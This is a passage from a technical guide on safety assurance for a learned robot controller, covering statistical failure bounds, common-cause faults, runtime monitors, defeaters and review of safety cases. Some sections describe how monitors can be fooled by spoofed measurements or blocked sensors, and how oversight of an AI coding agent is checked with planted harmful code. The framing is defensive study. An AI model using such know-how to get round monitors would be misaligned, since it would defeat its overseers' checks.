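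Many published guarantees combine the categories, so a reviewer has to read the assumptions. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) describes a method that checks several actions that a policy proposes and executes only those with a safety certificate. Its theorem holds however the robot chooses among the certified actions, but it assumes that the robot stays close to its predicted path and that the hazard stays close to its forecast. The paper calibrates the forecast's margin on recorded data, which requires that the hazard not react to the robot. A worker at the kitting bench pulls her hand back when the arm approaches, so the guarantee would not cover her without a new argument. The paper also does not calibrate the robot's own prediction error.

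Kim and colleagues warn that evidence from one part of a system can't replace evidence about another. A proof that the kitting robot's plan puts the parts in the right order does not show that its gripper will touch a hand gently. They also distinguish robustness from safety. A VLA that still fills trays under dim light is more robust, but that result is evidence about safety only if the test also measures a hazard, such as contacts with people.

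### What AMLAS and AMLAS-RL add

Evidence about a policy's data and training can help explain why it should behave well in situations that nobody tested, which test results do not explain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method called AMLAS for building a safety case for a learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces records and an argument for why they are sufficient. AMLAS is designed mainly for conventional supervised learning, such as recognising road signs, and not for generative models.

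In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to policies that learn by trial and error. Their version, AMLAS-RL, fits the kitting robot better because developers use it to assess sequences of actions instead of single outputs. But the VLA learned from recorded demonstrations, so its developer would still have to adapt the data stage.

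That stage covers four properties of the data. For the kitting robot, the data are relevant if they come from the same type of camera in the same position. They are accurate if the recorded movements were safe, with no unnoticed bumps against an elbow. They are balanced if they don't come almost entirely from one fast worker, and complete if they include gloves, heavy trays and low sun. Agia uses influence functions to trace a policy's successes and failures back to particular demonstrations, which could help here. If several dangerous reaches trace back to one person's recordings, the developer knows which data to inspect.

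AMLAS-RL also requires three separate plans, for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones:

| Measure | Requirement | 1,000 developer trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
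|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass the random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The developers would probably not have learned this from more random trials, because few of them start there.

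Even the random trials are weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials has a 95% lower bound of about 57%, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, establishing that would take about 10,000 trials. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the table reports an average of 15.5, and many missions could have exceeded the limit without raising the average above it.

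The vehicle's developers followed a careful process and still produced a policy that failed. The process was valuable because it exposed the failure, but the developers could not have used it to predict the failure rate, since the same data and training procedure can produce a better or worse policy depending on random choices during training. Good records of the kitting robot's training data therefore make its test results easier to believe, but the developer can't use them to replace any of the 5,990 demands.

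### An evidence audit

An auditor can trace each number in the top claim back to raw logs. Every log should identify the VLA's parameters, the monitor's threshold, the software release, the robot and the calibration date of the instruments. The auditor then recalculates the result and counts the trials started. If the trial numbers run to 6,212 but the report includes only 5,990, the developer has to explain the other 222. One failure among them would raise the upper bound from 5 to 7.6 in 10,000.

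Recalculation shows that the delivery vehicle's reported collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, so the paper must have left out some detail of how collisions were counted. As printed, one of the formal requirements is that the vehicle *collide* in at least 60% of missions, because the codes for collision and arrival are swapped. The penalty in the reward formula also has the wrong sign. The reported results suggest that the software did what Imrie and colleagues intended, but an auditor would have to check the code to confirm this.

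The auditor compares the dates of the tests with the dates of changes to the VLA and the thresholds to look for tuning on the test set. The betting guarantee described above holds only if nobody trained the policy on the test data. Choosing the best of several versions by their results on one test causes a similar problem. If ten versions all have failure rates exactly at the limit and each faces an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The final test therefore needs encounters that the developers have not seen, and the auditor should ask how many earlier versions the developers put through a similar test.

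People outside the development team should then relabel a sample of the outcomes, using a written definition and without knowing which version they are watching. Suppose the original labellers found 3 dangerous commands in 1,000 encounters. The new labellers review 200 of the 997 encounters labelled safe and find one more dangerous command. This suggests about five missed commands in all, which would bring the total to 8 and the upper bound to about 1.4%. The claim of 1% would no longer hold, and the team would have to relabel the whole set.

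Missing conditions are harder to find because they leave no failures in the log. The auditor can list the conditions in the operating domain and count the trials for each combination. Three kinds of light, four kinds of clothing, three loads and two hand speeds make 72 combinations. Even if the developer spread 5,990 demands evenly, each combination would get about 83, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above 3.5%. Workers at the benches can point out which combinations are common and which conditions are missing from the list. If there are no trials with gloves in low sun, the developer can run some or exclude that combination from the operating domain, in which case the robot has to recognise it and stop.

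## How to combine the four claims into one estimate of risk

For a single encounter with a person, the risk budget comes down to one multiplication:

chance of harm = chance that the VLA commands a dangerous motion × chance that protection fails, given that command.

This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and the budget's cautious convention that every failure of protection is harmful, so it doesn't assume that the VLA and its protection fail independently. The developer can still get a wrong answer by measuring the last factor on the wrong demands.

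### How two correct figures can hide ten times the target risk

Suppose engineers choose encounters at random from ordinary work and inject a dangerous command into each. Protection fails on 5 in 10,000 of these demands, which just meets its limit. All the failures happen in low sun, which affects 1% of encounters and makes the depth sensor miss 5% of hands. (All the kitting robot's numbers are again illustrative.)

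Low sun also dazzles the VLA's cameras. The VLA commands a dangerous motion in 10% of low-sun encounters and in about 0.9% of the others, so its average is still 1%. Over 10,000 hours, this gives:

| | Low sun | Other light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Dangerous commands | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Failures of protection | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Protection fails on 10 of the VLA's 2,000 dangerous commands, or 5 in 1,000. As a result, the robot causes ten harmful contacts when the target allows only one, even though the 1% and 5 in 10,000 figures are both correct.

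Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the general problem. Some demands are harder than others, so if one part fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other part is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown repeatedly that engineers cannot assume independent failures. For two parts A and B, the chance that both fail is

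chance that A fails × chance that B fails + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the same scenes are hard for both. In the low-sun example, the product is 5 in a million encounters and the covariance adds another 45 in a million.

Developers rarely know the covariance, and without it the two averages do little to narrow the estimate of risk. The robot would cause no harmful contacts of this kind if the VLA never erred in the scenes where protection would fail, and 100 in 10,000 hours if the VLA erred in all of them.

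The remedy is to test protection on demands in the same proportions that the VLA's own errors produce. If a tenth of 5,990 test demands were in low sun, protection would fail about 30 times, enough to reveal the problem. The developer first has to find out the conditions in which the VLA errs. If 20 of the first 200 dangerous commands happen in low sun, the true share could be from about 6% to 15%. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows how to estimate a bound when the test demands and the real ones come in different proportions.

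A correction that covers every possible difference is too weak to help here. Sinha and colleagues limit a monitor's miss rate, given a fault, to

target miss rate + 1 ÷ (number of calibration faults + 1) + distance between calibration faults and real faults.

The distance is the largest difference between the probability of any event among the injected demands and its probability among the VLA's own errors. Low sun accounts for 1% of the injected demands and 10% of the VLA's own errors, so the distance is at least 0.09. The formula's upper bound on the miss rate is therefore above 9%, although the true rate is 0.5%.

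### Tracing common causes

Low sun is a common cause in the environment. Others are inside the robot or in its development, and the developer can look for them by listing everything that two parts share:

| Shared item | How one fault can defeat several parts | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or depth sensor | The VLA steers towards a hand it cannot see, and the monitor measures no hand | Dazzle or cover the sensor during a reach |
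| Training set | The VLA and a learned monitor both learned from recordings without gloves | Test with clothing that neither has seen |
| Processor | A crowded scene slows the VLA's correction and the monitor's alarm | Load the processor fully and time the alarm |
| Power supply | A voltage dip restarts the monitor while the arm keeps moving | Reduce the voltage in the middle of a movement |
| Written requirement | The monitor and the brakes both rely on a hand speed of at most 1 metre per second | Measure how fast workers reach |
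| Simulator | Tests of every part use the same unrealistic glare | Repeat a sample of scenes on the real robot |

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) gives a similar list for Simplex designs and adds shared communication, timing and memory. It warns that separating the controllers in the architecture does not establish that they are independent enough. Adding a second copy of a learned component doesn't help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components often share design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this problem. For the kitting robot, a radar that is unaffected by sunlight would help more than a second depth camera. A person and the machine can also fail from the same cause, since the sun that blinds the camera may dazzle the worker who should press the stop button.

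Engineers sometimes create a common cause of failure while trying to reduce false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe on 8 February 2005, with plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers issued the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because they normally measured the level more accurately. A kitting robot would have the same flaw if its developer suppressed the distance alarm whenever the VLA's cameras showed nobody nearby.

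### When one channel may be perfect

An assessor can avoid dealing with the covariance if one part is simple enough. Littlewood worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design fault.

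Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect for this to happen.
3. As a cautious assumption, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Either B contains a fault or it does not, and this is the same on every demand. A demand that is hard for A therefore does not make B more likely to be imperfect.
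5. The chance that both fail is at most the chance that A fails × the chance that B is imperfect.

The product is valid because it uses B's chance of being imperfect instead of B's failure rate. This chance is the share of programs that would be imperfect if comparable teams produced them with the same methods, and an assessor must estimate it from proofs, analysis and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for highly assured software. These values exclude hardware failures such as worn brakes, which need their own term.

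An assessor can also be wrong about both systems for one reason, such as a mistaken requirement. The bound therefore gets an extra term C for common causes:

system failure ≤ C + chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect.

If C is 1 in 100,000, A is 1 in 1,000 and B is 1 in 100, adding C to the product of A and B gives a total of 2 in 100,000. If both A and B improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends 1 in 100,000 as the lowest figure anyone should claim for common-cause faults.

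This limit would be too high for the kitting robot if the developer treated the VLA as channel A and each encounter as a demand. The target allows harm in 5 of every million encounters, so a C of 10 in a million would be twice the target even before considering the VLA or the protection.

### Monitors, unneeded stops and learned detectors

Littlewood and Rushby adapt the result to a complex system that runs continuously while a simple monitor checks it:

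undetected failures per hour ≤ M + failures per hour × chance that the monitor is imperfect.

M covers failures of shared mechanisms such as sensors. The kitting robot's VLA commands 0.2 dangerous motions per hour. Even if M were zero and the fallback never failed, the monitor could have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being imperfect. A weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 would allow two harmful contacts in 10,000 hours.

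These contacts might not be spread evenly across a fleet, because all the robots run the same monitor. If the monitor is perfect, no robot has an undetected failure. If it has a fault, every robot shares it, and the cautious assumption is that the monitor then misses every dangerous command. The average could therefore meet the target even though a buyer would face a small chance of a very bad outcome.

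A monitor can also cause harm by acting when it should not. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had classified real roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset a data bus as if it were faulty. The monitor met its specification, but the property it checked was a poor sign of a faulty bus. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the rate of unneeded activations, multiplied by the harm each one causes, to the total risk.

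The kitting robot's claim allows one false alarm per hour, or 10,000 in 10,000 hours. If one in 200,000 of the resulting stops injured someone, for example by keeping a hand trapped, false alarms would add 0.05 harmful contacts to the total.

Perfection is also hard to support with tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that a long run without failures could come from a perfect program or from one that fails extremely rarely. They therefore ask only for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

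system failure ≤ ε × (1 − q) + chance that A fails × q,

where q is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures in its lifetime. Fifty kitting robots would produce about 40,000 demands in a single year, so the same assurance for that year would need an ε of about 2.5 in 10 million.

Neither version fits most learned monitors. One observed failure disproves a claim of perfection, and the kitting robot's monitor already has four late or missing alarms in 10,000. Its failure rate is also far above any useful ε. Even a fault-free monitor uses indirect signs of danger, which are more reliable in some scenes than others. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that an assessor should assign a reliability to the match between sign and danger, because that match varies from one demand to the next.

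The better candidates on the kitting robot are the rule "brake when the measured gap falls below 0.4 metres", the limit on gripper force, and perhaps a hard-wired limit on arm speed. The braking rule can be perfect only for the measured gap, so hands that the sensor misses belong in M.

Some assessors may want to claim that two imperfect parts fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* considers an assessor who is only partly sure of this. If the assessor is 90% sure for the kitting robot, the expected result is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11 harmful contacts in 10,000 hours, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt.

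### Testing protection whole or in parts

The developer can test the monitor and fallback controller together or separately. The trial counts for 95% confidence are the ones already worked out, but the tests reveal different faults:

| Test | Failure-free trials | Failure rate supported | What it reveals best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection end to end | 5,990 | 5 in 10,000 | Lost alarms, slow handovers, parts that interfere | A weak part that another part compensates for |
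| Monitor alone | 7,488 | 4 in 10,000 | Which scenes cause late or missing alarms | An alarm that never reaches the brakes |
| Fallback controller alone | 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | The effects of load, wear and arm position | Alarms that come too late to be useful |

The separate tests need 37,444 trials in total, over six times as many as the end-to-end test, and they support a weaker conclusion. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is greatest if the two errors never happen in the same test programme, and even then it is at most 10%. Both bounds therefore hold together with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the errors are related. To reach 95% for both, the developer would need 97.5% for each, which takes 9,221 trials for the monitor and 36,887 for the fallback controller.

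The developer can avoid most of these trials by dropping the separate allowance for each part. Suppose each part completes 5,990 independent trials without a failure. If the two failure rates added up to more than 5 in 10,000, the chance of both parts passing every trial would have been about 5% or less. These 11,980 trials therefore support the limit on protection as a whole, but they don't show how much each part contributes to the combined failure rate.

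When a whole system is too large or slow to test, engineers may have to test its parts instead. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives a bound on the whole system's probability of failure on demand from failure-free tests of its components. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the test plan that gives the best bound for a fixed maximum number of component tests.

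A robot can pass an end-to-end test despite a fault that becomes dangerous later. Suppose the kitting robot's alarm comes after 0.12 seconds instead of 0.1, but new brakes stop the arm in 0.15 seconds instead of 0.2. With a hand approaching at 1 metre per second, the arm stops about 3 centimetres away and the robot passes. Once the brakes have worn to their permitted limit, the same late alarm leaves the arm 3 centimetres too little room to stop. It is probably best to use the end-to-end test to measure the failure rate and smaller separate tests to measure each part's margin.

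### Risks that add up over time

A kitting robot that exactly meets its target rate causes one harmful contact per 10,000 hours on average. The chance of at least one in that time is about 63%. A robot that works 4,000 hours in its first year has a 33% chance of causing at least one that year.

A safety filter that makes a fresh decision at every step needs a much stricter limit than the budget's figure per encounter. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a filter that decides which of a policy's proposed actions the robot may carry out. Limits that hold separately at each step can only be combined by adding them. At 20 commands a second, the kitting robot makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If each had a 1 in a million chance of a dangerous mistake, the sum would be 0.072 per hour, 720 times the target.

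The true risk may be much lower than the sum, because one mistaken estimate of a hand's position can spoil a hundred decisions in a row, and the sum counts that mistake a hundred times. Counting whole encounters avoids some of this repetition. Zhao and colleagues similarly define a demand on a reactor as the whole period from when it leaves safe operation until it shuts down.

Wan and colleagues' main alternative is a single bound for the whole period:

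chance of any violation ≤ Γ + sum of the decision errors + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the region the filter estimates for it. The decision errors are the chances, at each step, that the filter's calculation approves an action that is unsafe somewhere in that region. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. If the filter checks the region with a deterministic calculation instead of random sampling, the decision errors are zero, leaving Γ + η.

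This bound holds whatever the policy proposes, so the kitting robot's developer could drop the VLA's 1% from the calculation. But Γ + η would then have to stay below 5 in a million per encounter.

Risk can also accumulate through retries. Suppose a filter has a 5% chance of approving any unsafe action, and the VLA keeps proposing actions until one passes. If the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that one gets through is 40% within 10 proposals and 92% within 50. If the same sensor error affects all the proposals equally, retries don't raise the risk. Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by controlling the chance that the whole set of approved actions contains an unsafe one, so a policy can search the set any number of times.

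No filter can distinguish situations that look the same to its sensors. For an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, Wan and colleagues prove that

chance of approving an unsafe action + chance of refusing the safe one + difference between the readings ≥ 1.

The difference is 0 when the readings have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the kitting robot's sensor gives the same readings for an empty bin and a worker in a reflective sleeve. A filter that lets the robot move 99% of the time when the bin is empty will let it move just as often when the worker's arm is there. More computing power would not change this. The developer can keep such sleeves out of the workspace, allow only movements that are safe in both cases, or stop the robot whenever the readings fit both. The results are mathematical, so they do not show how small Γ can be on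 a real robot.

### Monitors that make random errors, and errors that have no rate

Kaczmarek (2026), in *Neurocomputing*, derives a bound on the probability of failure over a finite period when the monitor is imperfect. Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor that makes random errors and calculates the bound from its measured miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of detection delays. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes this bound as the strongest existing guarantee of its kind.

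The measured rates must describe how the monitor behaves in service. For the kitting robot, using a miss rate measured on random demands would reintroduce the low-sun error into the calculation.

Al-Eryani objects that no rate describes an attacker. The paper studies mobile networks, where phones supply many of the measurements that a monitor uses. An attacker who controls enough phones can make a safe and an unsafe situation produce identical measurements. A monitor can respond by assuming the worst situation that fits the measurements, but the attacker may then be able to force unnecessary switches to the fallback. Measurements that the attacker cannot influence help a great deal. In Al-Eryani's example network, three of them raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

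A worker at the kitting bench could cause a similar problem without meaning any harm. If she is tired of false stops, she might tape over the depth sensor, and she would do it on the busiest days, when people reach past the robot most often. Sensor trials would not predict how often this happens. The developer needs a sensor check that stops the robot when the view is blocked, and fewer false alarms so that people have less reason to cover the sensor.

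### Combining confidence in assumptions

Every bound so far depends on assumptions, for example that the brakes are within limits and the load weighs at most 5 kilograms. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, 2026) explicitly assumes that the true rates of perception error lie within intervals learned from data. If they do, every action the method allows meets a stated safety level. Any doubt about the intervals has to be added to the risk estimate.

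Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to monitor such assumptions during operation. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers prove its behaviour safe in a model, under six assumptions. Three always matter, including that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts. The others depend on the situation: if the vehicle currently detects an obstacle, it doesn't matter whether it would have missed one. (The formula in the paper swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, so a developer should follow the explanation in its text.)

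Multiplying the confidence in each assumption treats the assumptions as independent, but one cause can undermine several of them. Murky water, for example, can cause missed obstacles, false obstacles and wrong distances all at once. Whether the product is too high or too low depends on the argument. If an argument needs five assumptions to hold, each with 99% confidence, the product is about 95.1%. Adding up the five 1% doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of 95%, and if all five assumptions fail together, the true figure is 99%, so a shared cause does little harm here. But if the argument needs only one of two monitors to work, a shared cause can make the product of their miss rates far lower than the real chance that both miss.

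The combined confidence is a lower limit on the chance that the robot is safe, not an accident rate, because a violated assumption often causes no harm. A confidence of 95% therefore cannot show that the risk is as low as 5 in a million. The kitting robot could still slow down when the confidence falls. Ruchkin and colleagues present the method as a plan and leave the composition to be worked out.

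### The kitting robot's total

The ten harmful contacts in low sun rule out the original design. Suppose the developer fits blinds to keep low sun off the benches, excludes low sun from the operating domain and makes the robot stop if it occurs anyway. The VLA's error rate stays below 1%. Protection is then tested on 7,488 end-to-end demands, mixed in the same proportions as the VLA's errors after these changes, and completes them all without a failure. This supports an upper limit of 4 protection failures per 10,000 demands.

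The human override lowers the risk estimate only for the forklift aisle, because it gets no credit for preventing strikes. The workers' first drills support an override success rate of only 40%. Suppose the base takes 4 wrong turns without an alarm in 10,000 hours, and 1 in 20 entries into the aisle leads to a harmful contact.

| Source of harm | Calculation for 10,000 hours | Harmful contacts |
|---|---|---|
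| Strikes after a dangerous command | 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.0004 | 0.80 |
| Wrong turns that nobody stops | 4 × 0.6 × 1/20 | 0.12 |
| Unneeded stops | 10,000 × 1/200,000 | 0.05 |
| Gripper force limit fails | 10,000 × 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.98 |

The total just meets the target of 1. The lines can be added whether or not the hazards are independent, because the average total equals the sum of the individual averages.

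The evidence has no line in the table, but it determines how much confidence the total deserves. Three of the inputs (the VLA's 1%, protection's 4 in 10,000 and the workers' 40%) are 95% bounds, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For 95% confidence overall, each bound would need about 98.3%. Protection would then have to complete 10,234 demands without a failure instead of 7,488. The VLA's 3 dangerous commands in 1,000 encounters would still support the 1% bound. The workers' bound would be slightly weaker, but the total would stay below 1.

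The remaining inputs have no such bounds. If half the entries into the aisle led to harm instead of one in 20, that line alone would be 1.2 and the robot would miss its target. The developer should find out how often people are in the aisle before running another 2,700 protection tests.

### When to refuse a single number

A reviewer should reject the combined estimate if the developer tested protection only on random or injected demands and cannot show how they resemble the VLA's own errors. In the low-sun example, the component figures were consistent with anything from 0 to 100 harmful contacts, which a single estimate of 1 would have hidden. The developer should publish the range, or make a claim that does not rely on the VLA behaving safely.

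The same applies when a guessed input could change the verdict, as in the forklift aisle. A range for that input is more useful than a total with two decimal places. If people may deliberately interfere with the sensors, the developer should describe what they could do and how the robot would respond, because a rate from ordinary operation does not cover such interference.

A single total is also misleading when it combines very different risks. The target counts a bad bruise and a death as one harmful contact each, so a change that prevents ten bruises and causes one death would look like an improvement. Deaths and permanent injuries need their own limit, as do especially dangerous conditions such as low sun.

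## How to challenge the argument and keep it valid after changes

The kitting robot is estimated to make 0.98 harmful contacts in 10,000 hours, only 0.02 below its target. One missing hazard, one doubtful test or retraining the VLA could therefore overturn the top claim. The developer needs people to challenge the argument before release and a rule for reopening it afterwards.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

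Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the claim is that the kitting robot's arm stops within 0.2 seconds, a reliable measurement of 0.3 seconds rebuts it, while the discovery that nobody had calibrated the timer undercuts it.

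New support may be enough to answer an undercutting defeater. To answer a rebutting one, the developer has to show that the contrary evidence is wrong, or else change the robot or the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues collected typical defeaters in workshops with outside experts and listed possible answers to each. The answers for monitors fall into four groups: gather more or stricter evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim, or change the form of the argument, for example by arguing that a learned monitor rarely fails instead of arguing that it is correct.

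### A defeater for each part of the argument

All the numbers in these five examples are illustrative.

The monitor subclaim fails if a tray in the gripper hides a worker's hand from the depth sensor until the gap is 0.2 metres. When a hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the alarm has to sound by the time the gap is 0.25 metres, so every such case is a miss. If this happens in 1 in 100 dangerous encounters, the monitor misses at least 100 in 10,000, 25 times its limit. The 7,488 failure-free tests of protection don't rule out this defeater if the arm carried only single parts. The developer should repeat them with trays, and will probably have to add a second sensor above the bench. Otherwise, the top claim has to exclude carrying trays near people.

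The controller subclaim relies on 1,000 encounters in which the VLA commanded 3 dangerous motions. If the workers knew that engineers were watching and moved more carefully than usual, that would undercut the 1% figure without showing that it is wrong. The developer can repeat the count on ordinary shifts, after the novelty has worn off. If that isn't possible, the developer could assume a rate of 2% and limit the top claim to 10 encounters an hour instead of 20, which leaves the estimated number of strikes unchanged.

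Suppose a manager has since cut the night shift to one worker, who spends half her time in the storeroom. For the human override to stop the claimed 40% of wrong turns, she would have to stop 80% of those that happen while she is present, but workers stopped only 57% in their first drills. Without any credit for the override, the aisle line in the risk estimate rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the total to 1.06, so the robot misses its target. Night drills would measure the true rate. A magnetic strip in the floor that cuts power to the wheels would make that rate matter much less. The developer could also restrict the top claim to shifts with at least two people at the benches.

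An auditor might undercut the evidence subclaim by finding that an engineer changed the monitor's distance limit after the first 3,000 of the 7,488 demands. The 4,488 demands run after the change show only that the failure rate is at most 6.7 in 10,000, which raises the estimate for strikes from 0.80 to about 1.3. The developer can run 3,000 more demands with the released limit or narrow the top claim to 12 encounters an hour.

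The side claim that the hazard list is complete fails if a forklift can bump the stationary robot and push it into a worker. All four subclaims would still be true, because the VLA commanded nothing dangerous and the robot had already stopped. The total allows only one such accident in 500,000 hours, and no affordable trial could demonstrate a rate that low. Steel posts between the aisle and the benches are the obvious fix. Without them, the top claim should cover only hours when no forklifts run.

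### The review, the counter-case and the register of doubts

Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, makes this kind of attack a standard part of a safety case. Reviewers first check that every step follows and is supported by evidence. They then search for defeaters and judge how much the remaining doubts matter.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The case assesses the coding agent, not a robot policy, but a robot developer could use much the same review. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who write the case and the manager who decides.

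Their register lists 18 defeaters, each with the claim it attacks, its status and its severity. They left 17 unresolved and rated six of those high, at least for part of the argument. One of the 18 was that nobody had derived the top claim's limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

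A review of the kitting robot's case could go as follows:

1. The developer freezes a version of the case and gives it to people outside the team, including a brake engineer, a statistician and someone who works at the benches.
2. Each reviewer works alone at first and applies a fixed list of prompts to every claim, such as "too late", "missing" and "someone else". Barrett and colleagues borrow this technique from hazard studies in the process industries.
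3. One reviewer writes a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim: "The robot causes more than 1 harmful contact per 10,000 hours." It has the same structure as the safety case and needs evidence too.
4. The developer answers each defeater in writing. Unresolved ones go into the register, with a severity, the test that would settle the matter, the person responsible and a date.
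5. The person who will accept the risk shows that they understand the case. Barrett and colleagues suggest planting an error in it to see whether the decision-maker notices, or asking which claims would fail if one part changed. They designed these tests but haven't tried them.
6. The verdict is that this understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

Decision-makers also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A plant director does not need to know how the depth sensor works internally if she has good reason to trust the people who tested it. But she should not sign until she understands why the tests had to match the VLA's own errors.

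Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the "risk owners" responsible for assessing hazards and ensuring that somebody deals with them. At RobotCorp, the head of product development makes the decision, and its stated purpose is to speed up product development. The head of product development is a poor choice of decision-maker because they would benefit from a favourable verdict. For the kitting robot, the plant director who answers for the workers' safety should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and should be free to refuse. If she accepts it, the manufacturer still has its legal duties.

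### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so a developer may want a language model to review them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump. The models checked whether each argument was understandable, used the notation correctly, was complete enough and withstood criticism. They produced 960 reviews across three prompt styles and five repeats.

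One assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1, given a worked example and step-by-step instructions, had the best average, 1.95. However, its reviews scored 1.9 for usefulness when they checked notation and only 3.0 when they criticised the argument, the task that matters most for finding defeaters. All four models sometimes invented facts. For example, Gemini wrongly reported that a goal in the infusion pump's case had no support, apparently because another goal had the same label.

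The models also disagreed about the quality of the cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The models' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons.

These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. A more lasting limitation is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed. The kitting robot's developer could find out by planting 20 known errors in a copy of the case and counting how many a model reports.

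Expert opinion is also an uncertain measure. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts showed little agreement when they rated defeaters from a language model. The paper proposes an automatic rating method to make the scores more consistent, but a consistent score can still be wrong. For now, a language model is most useful for suggesting doubts that people then investigate. If it finds no problems, the developer should not cite that as evidence of safety.

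### The objection that safety cases seek confirmation

People who write a safety case start with the conclusion that the robot is safe enough and then spend months looking for support, usually while their employer waits to sell the robot. This makes it easy for them to notice favourable evidence and explain away the rest.

Defeaters and counter-cases are meant to counter confirmation bias by making the search for contrary evidence part of the job. Barrett and colleagues add prompts aimed at the same bias, such as whether the safety case's writers have left out awkward facts, or have made the case consistent only by drawing the system's boundary more narrowly.

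The RobotCorp trial gives this reply some support. The team had assumed, following a Google DeepMind safety case, that oversight would work as well on an AI agent as on human employees. This assumption had no number attached, so no measurement could have refuted it. The team replaced it with a claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful code changes that the checks catch.

But RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody had revenue to lose. The team also reported finding no suppressed doubts, although it left misuse and honest mistakes by the agent to other safety cases. Those two branches account for three-quarters of the permitted probability of harm. Leaving them out was reasonable for a trial of a method, but a real decision-maker would have to see the other cases.

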